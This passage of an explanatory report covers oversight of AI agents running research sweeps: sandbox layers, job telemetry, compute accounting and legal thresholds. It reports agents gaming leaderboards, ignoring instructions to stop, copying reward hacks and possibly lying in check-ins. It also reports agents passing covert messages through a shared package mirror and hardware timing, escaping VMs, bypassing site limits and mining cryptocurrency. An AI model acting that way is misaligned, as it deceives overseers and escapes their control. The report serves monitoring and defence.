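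Hogan and colleagues estimate that about one campaign in five would benefit from a person stepping in, and they suggest a brief check every 15 to 20 runs. They are concerned with unproductive searches, not misconduct. Even so, at the pace of Li's sweep, someone would have to check about once an hour, day and night.

### Asking the agents what they are doing

The problems in those two projects came mainly from mistakes, but Arcadia Impact's alignment team, which uses agents to automate AI safety research, has seen agents deliberately optimize for the score. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and produce a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. Software scores every submission on held-out data and posts it to a leaderboard. The agents can read each other's work.

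The team's most useful tool for understanding these runs is the "check-in". Researchers copy an agent's conversation, either partway through a run or after it ends, and ask the copy what it is working towards. A judge model compares the answer and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher wanted, then gives a score from 0, for an agent working only to improve the measurement, to 100, for one working towards the intended result.

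In one run, the agents had to train a model to complete arbitrary bundles of associations, such as red, dog and triangle, when given part of one. The score rose steadily, and the researcher concluded that the run had gone well and that all the agents had stayed focused. Check-ins then revealed that one agent had ended its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had decided that the public test was uninformative and was optimising directly against the held-out one. A third had concluded that the held-out score was mostly noise and had made more than ten submissions in a row with almost the same settings, in case one scored well by chance.

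Resubmitting works because the leaderboard keeps the best result, even if it came from luck. The team considered all this minor because it did not spoil the run as a whole, but the researcher had missed it. The team suspects that people who ask an AI to analyse the logs will usually ask it to look for what they already expect to find.

In another run, the agents had to build a backdoor into a model, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive further training. Their scores reached the maximum almost at once, so they devised harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that worked. The team calls this by far the most successful of the three runs, and a repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way. The agents may have done better research because they could no longer raise their scores, although two runs of one task are weak evidence for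 that.

Even this run was difficult to verify. As it went on, the agents described their work in increasingly dense private shorthand, and people struggled to tell what a submission had tested. The team reports that this happens in all its long runs. Anyone relying on the agents' own summaries may therefore find them harder to read as the work becomes more complicated.

In the last case, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were picking up their opinions from Claude, and language models judged the post. The agents worked out how the judges behaved, noticed that the scores varied by chance, and kept resubmitting the same text, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. When the team told the agents to return to research, they kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. The team acknowledges that the task may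 have encouraged this, because fixing the conclusion in advance could have suggested to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable.

The team ran the task again with a different Claude model and no interventions. The agents behaved much the same way, and the researcher dismissed the entire run. This time the check-ins revealed good work the researcher had missed. One agent had restarted with an empty context and begun gathering data from an online forum instead of resubmitting, but it went back to pursuing a higher score as soon as it lost first place. Other agents had used outside AI models to test their claims.

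The team warns that agents can lie in a check-in, so a reassuring answer is weak evidence. An admission is more useful because a researcher can check it against the submissions. Ten near-identical entries in a row, for example, are easy to confirm. Nobody can tell from only three runs, chosen as illustrations, how common this behaviour is.

### Reading the transcripts of automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude agents that looked for ways to make other models safer. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model, tested it and tried again. A method's score was how much it closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average. Methods from six human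 safety researchers closed 20%, but the humans could not test and revise theirs.

Anthropic barred the Claude agents from passing their own alignment directly to the model in training and from using methods that damaged the model's general abilities. A monitoring agent enforced these limits by reading every method before it ran. After the experiments, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%).

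Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting test answers from a remote service and by selecting favourable results. A proposed method might not mention either, so a monitor that reads only proposals could approve one and miss the cheating that followed. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.8 caught most of the cheating because Claude still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The monitor found 39 cases, and that count alone doesn't show how many it missed.

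Anthropic does not say in its summary what happened to the results from those 39 transcripts. To check the overall findings, the researchers tested the best methods on benchmarks Claude had not seen during the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still worked.

The stakes are higher when such a sweep helps train a model for release. In a further test, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. If the agent had cheated on the tests, a laboratory that adopted such a method could release a model less safe than its scores suggested.

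### When agents can see each other's results

Li's agents saw a list of the best configurations, AlphaLab's read shared notes, and Arcadia's could open each other's submissions. Sharing work like this helps agents build on good ideas, but it can also spread cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured the effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

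Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the problem. In some experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, while the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who worked without it. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest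 work.

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then read the record still cheated. The rejected code showed them how to pass the faulty test, which no program could pass without cheating.

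Warnings from other agents worked better, especially early on. After a chat message pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% if the cheat had already been accepted there. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings.

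Vaid also tested whether the cheating habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%. Similarly, the Arcadia agent went back to real research after a restart, so regular restarts may be worth trying in long sweeps.

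A sweep's leaderboard could serve the same role as Vaid's accepted label. When an agent finds a hack, its run gets a high score, the software ranks it near the top, and the other agents read it before choosing what to do next. Reverting a bad change would not be enough if the agents could still find it in the history. Automatic alerts could also become less effective. An alert for scores far above average works only while few runs use hacks. Once most do, the average rises and their scores no longer stand out.

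Vaid's experiments don't show how often this happens in real sweeps. Most of them began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and in all of them honest code was certain to fail. An agent tuning a network can usually make some honest progress, so it may be less likely to cheat. How often agents cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

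Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop it from spreading.

A larger collaboration had more encouraging results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a project by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked together for 12 weeks. The agents published studies with their code and data, reviewed each other's work and talked in chat rooms. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved outputs and confirmed every claim they checked.

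The agents were good at finding faults when they looked at code or ran it. One agent, the editor of a journal the agents had founded, read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. In one, the program meant to verify the answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

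Agents that read only the text of a paper did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions discussed the limitation. When another agent turned 156 major criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, only 77 of the criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion. A laboratory that asks a language model to review an agent's written summary should therefore expect both missed problems and false alarms.

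Several things could explain why these agents corrected themselves while Vaid's copied each other's cheats. In Ahmad and Schmidgall's project, negative results came to earn as much credit as positive ones, so an agent lost little by withdrawing a claim, whereas in a sweep only the best score counts. About two thirds of the project's agents also ran on Claude models, and none of its agents faced a faulty test that made honest success impossible. No experiment has tested these explanations separately. The two studies agree on one risk of sharing scores. Maier reports that in controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

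A laboratory could check claims against code and saved outputs, which takes much less compute than retraining every model. But it would have to keep those files for the losing runs too, which MLflow doesn't do when it logs a grid search.

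## What a sandbox contains, and what many runs still share

Since nobody reads most of the runs in a large sweep, developers also rely on sandboxes to limit what an agent can do before anyone notices. A sandbox has several layers, and each relies on the others to cover some risks. Sandboxing a sweep is harder than sandboxing a single run, because the runs usually copy one configuration and depend on the same services.

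### The layers of isolation

Suppose an agent in one run of the 18-run sweep writes a script and starts it. The script becomes a *process*, a running program with its own memory. The operating system stops it from reading other programs' memory or opening files its user account has no permission to open. Every modern computer provides this protection, so it takes almost no extra effort. But if all 18 runs use the same account on one machine, each can read and delete the others' files. The script can also contact any server the machine can reach.

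A *container* gives each run its own files and its own list of processes, so one run can't access another's. It can also cap the memory and processor time a run uses. Containers start quickly and run at nearly full speed, but someone has to package the software each run needs. All the containers on a machine still share its kernel, the central part of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code in one container reach the rest of the machine.

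A *virtual machine* has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical computer into several simulated ones, and code that takes over one should not be able to reach the others. Virtual machines need more memory than containers, usually take longer to start, and need extra setup to use graphics processors. Slimmed-down versions called microVMs reduce this overhead. Hypervisors can have flaws too. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) concludes that a traditional virtual machine is not enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills, and recommends minimal designs and fast patching.

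*Network rules* determine which addresses a run can contact. Without them, even a perfect virtual machine protects only the developer's own computers. In the evaluation that led to its incident report, AISI ran its agents in virtual machines, and none of the agents tried to break out. They could still act against outsiders because AISI had left internet access open. The strictest rule blocks all outgoing traffic, but then a run can't install software or download data. Most developers therefore allow connections to a few internal services. The sandbox's network rules don't control what those services do, so a run could reach the internet indirectly through a service that has its own connection.

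*Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that a run presents to other systems. If the network rules let a run reach a storage server, its credentials determine whether it can read, overwrite or delete files there. The safest arrangement is a separate credential for each run, with only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. A large sweep then needs a system that issues thousands of them, and a run that outlasts its credential may fail before it finishes. Even a strict credential doesn't protect against a flaw in the service that checks it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside evaluators to keep the keys for the model's API outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read them.

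An agent-directed sweep needs isolation for both the agent's environment and the training jobs the agent launches, which often run on other machines. If only the agent's environment is sandboxed, code the agent writes could do things on the cluster that the agent can't do directly.

None of these layers stops an agent from cheating with files it is allowed to use, such as scoring code left inside the sandbox.

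### Why a small risk grows in a sweep

Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a containment failure, meaning that an agent reaches something its sandbox should have blocked. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>.

That is about 0.2% for 18 runs, 10% for 1,000, 63% for 10,000 and 95% for 30,000. A risk that seems negligible for one run can therefore be unacceptable for a sweep.

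The runs of a sweep normally copy one configuration, so a mistake in its network rules affects all of them. Treating failures as independent would be plausible if each came from a separate accident, such as a fault in one machine.

Suppose one sweep in 100 starts with such a mistake, and each agent in that sweep has a 1 in 100 chance of finding and using it. Any given run still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, so with 10,000 runs per sweep, the average is still one failure per sweep. But 99 sweeps out of 100 now have no failures, and the other one has about 100.

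The chance that a sweep contains at least one failure is now only about 1%, far below the independent estimate of 63%. But a sweep with any failures now typically has 100, which would be practically impossible if failures were independent. The outcome could be even worse if the first agent to find the mistake can tell the others.

A record without failures is also weaker evidence of safety when runs share a sandbox configuration. If 30,000 independent runs passed without a failure, a developer could be about 95% confident that the risk per run was below 1 in 10,000. But if those runs came from ten sweeps of 3,000, with one configuration per sweep, they tested only ten configurations. Even if a quarter of all configurations had a serious mistake, there would be about a 6% chance that all ten were sound.

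One advantage of sharing a configuration is that a single check before launch can protect every run. Anthropic asks its partners to verify the configuration before each evaluation. It also recommends first having the model under test look for weaknesses, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic cites the number of runs, often hundreds or thousands, as a reason to do this testing at length beforehand. Such a check should find an open internet connection, but it could easily miss a weakness that only one agent in 10,000 would discover.

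Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox, and Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox software.

### What the runs share

Runs often share a package mirror, an internal server with copies of public software that runs can install without contacting the internet. Until July 2026, OpenAI gave each run its own container and set the network rules separately. According to the company's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, some workloads had no internet or tools, while others could install packages from a mirror or read web pages through a cache. OpenAI used the mirror to allow necessary installations while reducing direct contact with the outside, and it also made the runs more reliable.

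Many of these runs shared a credential for the mirror that let them write files as well as read them. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the mirror asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the mirror as a message board without exploiting a security flaw. An inspector checking any one container could have found it intact, even though the runs were no longer isolated from each other.

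In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the mirror and stopped giving new runs the shared credential. Within about two days, agents found another way to exchange messages through the mirror. It also became their main route to the internet because it could make outside connections that the containers could not.

These were training and evaluation runs rather than a hyperparameter search, but hyperparameter sweeps often have the same kind of shared services. In the 18-run sweep, the team might keep one copy of the training data on a shared disk instead of downloading it 18 times. If every run can write to that disk, an agent in one run could change the data for the other 17, and their scores would change for reasons unrelated to their settings. Making the disk read-only would prevent this with little effort.

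The experiment tracker needs more care because every run has to send it results. A key that can also read the whole project would let agents see each other's scores and notes. In an agent-directed sweep, this access is often intentional. One compromise is for separate software to pass on only the settings and scores. That would leave little room for messages between agents, but they would lose the explanations and code that help them build on earlier work.

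Runs that share no files may still share hardware. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that test agents at OpenAI passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI has since added monitoring for such channels. Giving every run its own physical hardware would remove many of them but be very expensive for a sweep of thousands of short runs.

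### Changes since the incidents

OpenAI first paused all runs of its most advanced models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided whether each workload could resume. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required stronger sandboxes for any workload that executed model-written code. It applied the strictest controls to its Astra models and to all cyber-related work.

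The technical report, published later that month, describes the new design. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set across the cluster. A mistake in one set alone should not let an agent out. High-risk workloads can read web pages only through a cache, while other research workloads can get live pages with case-by-case approval.

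OpenAI also removed shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable. According to the report, the services that sandboxes could still reach were "being isolated, restricted, or replaced" at the end of August.

On 20 September, another OpenAI model got online during a training run because of a misconfigured name server, a computer that translates web names into addresses. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days and then disconnected it from the internet entirely. Models in training now browse a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI plans to keep them offline until it has better safeguards.

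OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a test in which the company had its strongest models attack the new arrangement. According to Constantin, the models used hundreds of billions of tokens and found flaws, including ways out of the microVMs. OpenAI sent fixes to the affected open-source projects. It reported no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

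In OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sandboxes are still the main measure for models under research, but the company no longer relies on them alone. It concluded from the July incident that isolated environments could not by themselves contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about its own evaluations, acknowledging at the end of August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By then it had moved its high-risk internal cyber evaluations to stronger sandboxes. It had also blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters by default and retired some shared internal services, mostly through a security drive that began in April. Anthropic says the drive had missed evaluations, especially those run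 by other organisations.

Outside evaluators must now commit to running cyber tests of Anthropic's unreleased models in a hardened sandbox, normally with no connection except to the model itself. Anthropic follows the same practices internally, and in October it also cut live web access for all internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the October change followed cases in which Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

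AISI's virtual machines had not been breached, so its changes to containment concern internet access. It had allowed the connection so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Staff must now justify internet access, which AISI previously granted by default. Its sandboxing guidelines recommend adapting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation, and AISI argues that containment should not depend on a model refraining from testing the sandbox's limits. When it reported the incident in August, AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations but was still building them for the simulated networks on which it tests hacking skills.

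It is less clear how far these changes cover ordinary research sweeps. OpenAI's rule for model-written code should apply to an agent-directed sweep, because the agent writes or edits the training script. Anthropic's October change covers evaluations. For the most autonomous agents doing other internal work, Anthropic uses either a sandbox or a classifier that screens their actions, but does not specify which applies to an agent running a sweep. An academic group that runs the autoresearch template on its own machine has only the isolation it sets up itself.

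### What isolation costs researchers

Strict isolation has slowed research at both companies. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays", and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, many Astra workloads had still not moved to the new environments, with safety and alignment work first in the queue. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. In an earlier security drive, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

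In July, some outside security specialists told Alspach (2026) that tests of the most capable models may need fully sealed environments (*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI says this isn't practical yet because its tests need some outside connections to run and to let people monitor them. A fully sealed sweep also couldn't send results to an experiment tracker while it was running.

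How much a sweep loses without internet access depends on what it does. A grid search over learning rates needs a fixed dataset and a fixed set of packages, so a team can copy both into the sandbox before the search starts and then block the internet. An agent that searches the literature or tries unfamiliar software needs more access. A stored copy of the web provides some of that access, and it makes comparisons between runs fairer because every run uses the same pages. But if a page is missing from the copy, the agent may be unable to do its task.

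That can create its own safety problem. OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face incident were especially likely to probe their environment during training when the tools or internet access they expected did not work. In one case, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that its sandbox blocked. It kept looking for a solution and eventually attacked the package mirror. A team that takes a sweep offline therefore needs to check that the tasks are still possible. Anthropic asks its partners to do this, and to tell the agent plainly not to access the internet, rather than just that there is no connection.

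Even routine tuning can lead an agent to test the restrictions of its sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that often kept trying when it ran into these restrictions, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In the company's example, a benchmark task to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model had been working on the learning-rate schedule, the kind of setting that an ordinary hyperparameter sweep explores.

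## What job and compute logs show

A sandbox limits what a run can reach, but an agent can still misuse the processors it has. Signs of misuse may appear in the scheduler's job log and in hardware telemetry, the regular measurements of how hard each machine is working. The training script doesn't write either record, so an agent with ordinary permissions can't alter them the way it can alter what reaches the experiment tracker. These records show how much computing a run did, when and where, but not its purpose.

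### What the scheduler and the hardware record

On a shared cluster, each run of a sweep is usually one job. The scheduler records the owner's account, when the job was queued, started and ended, which machines it ran on, and its final status. At Acme, a data centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the job log also records how many processors and how much memory were requested, and the job's working directory, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024).

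A job's final status depends largely on the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops. Zero means success by convention, and Slurm, a common scheduler, marks a job as failed if its program returns anything else. A run that trains on the test answers will normally return zero.

The owner's name in the log can also be misleading. If an agent launches jobs from a researcher's account, the log lists the researcher as the owner. Giving each agent its own account would be an easy fix.

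Telemetry records what happened between a job's start and end. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured 756 GPUs in an academic cluster every second for 31 days and matched the measurements to Slurm's job records. Their software used less than 0.05% of each machine's processor time, so a laboratory could keep telemetry for every run of a sweep, including the ones it discards.

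| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whose account launched the job | Whether a person or an agent launched it |
| Times and machines | When and where the job ran, and its GPU-hours | Whether it spent that time on its task |
| Exit status | Whether the program stopped with an error | Whether it earned its score honestly |
| Utilisation and memory | Whether the GPU was busy and how much data it held | What it was computing |
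| Power | How much electricity the GPU drew | Which program needed it |
| Network traffic | How much data moved | What the data was and, usually, where it went |

GPU utilisation is easy to misread because Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time a GPU was doing any work. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that a job can show 100% utilisation on an A100, a data-centre GPU, while keeping only one of its 108 processing units busy. More detailed counters exist, but someone has to collect them.

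Network figures may combine traffic from several jobs. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that switches on the Japanese cluster of that name counted the traffic of many machines together, so the operators could not divide it among jobs. An investigator would learn much more about an agent contacting an outside server from a firewall that logs addresses.

Even researchers with full access to these records have to guess what jobs were for. The Acme study sorted jobs into types by department and by details such as the job's name. Lei and colleagues searched the job descriptions for keywords, a method they consider good enough only for coarse groups. In an agent-directed sweep, the agent may choose the job names, so a name like "lr_0.001_seed_2" is weak evidence of what the job ran.

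### Why a crash or a slow run is weak evidence

Jobs on research clusters often fail. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs run over 75 days in late 2017 on Philly, a Microsoft service. Errors ended 17.2% of them, and users killed another 13.5%. At Acme in 2023, about 40% of jobs failed. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 4 million jobs at Meta. On the larger of Meta's two research clusters, which received about 7,200 jobs a day, 60% of jobs completed, 24% failed, and the scheduler interrupted 10% to make room for more urgent work.

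At Acme, most failures came from programming errors and oversights such as a missing file, and jobs usually hit them early. On SAKURAONE, 16.9% of jobs failed, but they used only 0.3% of GPU time. Jobs that users cancelled used 73.5% of GPU time, mainly because people set long time limits and stopped training once it had converged or was no longer useful. Early stopping in a sweep adds many more unfinished runs by design.

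Suppose 10 agents in a 1,000-run sweep misbehave and all 10 of their runs crash. If 24% of the other 990 runs also fail, as on Meta's cluster, an investigator has about 248 failed runs to check. About 4% of these involve misbehaviour, compared with 1% of the whole sweep. But this assumes that misbehaviour always causes a crash. A run in which an agent cheats successfully need not crash, and an investigator who checks only failed runs would then miss it.

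The cause of a crash is often unclear as well. When several GPUs train one model, they regularly exchange results, and the program stops if one of them waits too long. Kokolis and colleagues note that the delay may come from the network or from another process that is stuck loading data. Jeon and colleagues wrote more than 230 rules for finding causes in the jobs' output, but 4.2% of failures matched none of them.

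Language models can help sort failed jobs by cause. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that finds the first error message in a job's log and uses a language model to classify the error as a hardware or code problem, based on about 500 lines of the surrounding log. The classification helps a scheduler decide whether to restart the job, but the method covers only runs that report an error.

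Slow runs are common too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites one study in which unusually slow machines affected 59% of large training jobs, and another in which slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs. The second study attributed the slowdowns mostly to uneven division of the work and pauses while programs freed memory, rather than to broken hardware.

Idle GPUs are just as ordinary. Lei and colleagues found that in jobs of at least two hours, GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the time and were nearly inactive with a program loaded for another 15%. Half of the jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues studied at Princeton used less than 5% of the GPU's computing capacity on average. One coding evaluation at Acme spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19% testing the programs the model had written, while the GPU sat idle. Runs of agents that use tools probably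 have similar idle periods.

Some misuse would make these figures look better to an operator looking for waste. Mining cryptocurrency, as one model did during reinforcement learning, raises a GPU's utilisation and may not lengthen the job if it fits into idle periods. Power draw is more informative here. One GPU that Lei and colleagues tracked drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and 110 watts with an inactive program loaded, so sustained high power during a supposed pause would deserve a closer look.

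### Using the sweep as its own baseline

One advantage of sweeps is that many similar runs show what is normal. Suppose a run should take 10 GPU-hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1 GPU-hour. A single run of 10.5 GPU-hours is unremarkable, since about 31% of legitimate runs would take at least that long.

Averaging many runs can reveal excess compute use that is too small to notice in a single run, because the average varies less than individual runs do. For *n* independent runs with standard deviation *σ*, the standard error of the average is *σ*/√*n*. If runs are expected to average 10 GPU-hours with a standard deviation of 1 GPU-hour, the standard error for 100 runs is 0.1 GPU-hours. An average of 10.5 GPU-hours, a 5% excess, would then be five standard errors above the expected average, which would happen by chance less than once in three million sweeps.

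The calculation needs a reliable expected average, such as one from earlier runs known to be free of misuse. If there were also 100 earlier runs, the uncertainty in their average reduces the excess from 5 standard errors to about 3.5. If the earlier runs contained the same misuse, the comparison would not reveal it.

The runs also have to be independent, and on a shared cluster they often aren't. Jeon and colleagues trained an image-recognition model on two servers and then added other jobs to the same machines. Its speed fell from 98 images a second to about 76, so the same training would have taken 30% longer. A busy week could slow a whole sweep in this way. If every pair of runs has a correlation *ρ*, the standard error becomes

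*σ* √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*).

Even a correlation of 0.05 between runs raises the standard error from 0.1 to 0.24 GPU-hours, which makes the 5% excess only about two standard errors. Adding more runs barely helps, because they share the same disturbance. Comparing sweeps that ran on the same machines at the same time would be better.

The average also hides misuse in a few runs. If only 10 of the 100 runs use 5% too much, the average rises by 0.5%, or half a standard error. A large diversion in one run is easier to find by checking each run separately, because a run that used 15 GPU-hours would be five standard deviations above the mean of the others.

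Finally, the runs must do comparable work. In the 18-run sweep, a 24-layer network should take roughly twice as long as a 12-layer one, so each run needs a baseline for its own depth. With six runs at each depth, a 5% excess in all six is only 1.2 standard errors. Agent runs vary much more in length, because one may finish in ten steps and another in a hundred. If their standard deviation were 50%, a 5% excess would have to appear across 2,500 runs to be five standard errors above the average.

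Some sweeps fix the duration of each run instead of the amount of work. Every run in Karpathy's autoresearch template trains for five minutes, so diverting processor time would reduce the number of training steps rather than lengthen the run. To detect this, the overseer would have to compare steps per GPU-hour, and the step count usually comes from the training script, which the agent can edit.

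A clear excess means that something changed, possibly a software update or a faulty cooling system. The overseer then has good reason to read that sweep's transcripts before those of another.

### Telling kinds of work apart

Researchers have also tried to identify jobs from their telemetry. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, trained classifiers to distinguish 26 neural-network architectures using about 60 seconds of GPU measurements. The best reached 93% accuracy on data from the middle of a job. Results were worse for the first minute, perhaps because many jobs begin by loading data similarly. A classifier like this could check whether a run is training the declared architecture, but only for architectures in the classifier's training data.

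Researchers have since worked on the simpler problem of telling whether a GPU is training a model, mainly to help governments verify compliance with rules on AI development. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did this with nine standard measurements taken once a second. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Some runs trained models, and others did work such as answering prompts, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It mislabelled 3.06% of the other work as training and missed 1.1% of the real training.

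In a large sweep, even those error rates produce many false alarms. If a laboratory applied the classifier to 10,469 ordinary training runs, the number in Li's sweep, it would mislabel about 115 of them. If 10 further runs had switched to mining and the classifier flagged them all, 8% of the alarms would be genuine. The errors might also cluster, since runs in a sweep resemble each other and the classifier could mislabel every run that shares an unusual design.

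Software on the machine supplies those measurements, so someone who controls the machine could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables. They distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of data. They tested only one GPU, and a laboratory would need a probe for each GPU it wanted to monitor. In both studies, detection was less reliable for some of the work that the researchers had disguised.

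The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could come to look more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model spends much of each training run generating attempts, which is inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes other distinctive features of very large training runs, such as many processors working at a steady rate and exchanging data in regular patterns. A sweep of small, short runs would lack most of these features.

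For oversight of agents, the bigger limitation is that overseers can learn little from a correct label about whether an agent misbehaved. A run that trains on the test answers would still be correctly labeled as training, and an agent that breaks into another computer may hardly use the GPU.

### Converting GPU-hours into operations

Laws that regulate AI by its computing power count arithmetic operations, not GPU-hours. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for converting one into the other:

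*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of processors, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak number of operations a second and *U* the fraction of that peak the job achieves.

Li's sweep used up to 16 H100s for 27 days. If all of them ran throughout, that is 16 × 27 × 24 = 10,368 GPU-hours, or about 37 million GPU-seconds. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. If they averaged 40% of that, the sweep performed about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. That is about one GPU-hour and 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations for each of the 10,469 completed runs.

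The 40% utilisation rate is an assumption, and the estimated total is proportional to it. At 15%, the estimate would be 5.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and at 50% it would be 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Nvidia's standard utilisation figure can't replace the assumption because it can overstate real use. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

### Whether discarded runs count towards legal thresholds

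The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The Commission also uses 10<sup>23</sup> operations as a rough test of whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Li's whole sweep used about a seventh of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Nearly 700 such sweeps would be needed to reach 10<sup>25</sup>, and nearly 7,000 to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

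Both laws set thresholds for a single model, however, so neither adds up sweeps this way. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and this exclusion covers most of the models a sweep produces.

A discarded run could still count towards the compute total of the model that the developer releases. For the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. It exempts evaluations, and experiments that help "only through lessons learnt by humans". If a team reads the results of the 18-run sweep and then trains a larger network with the best settings, it need not count the 18 runs.

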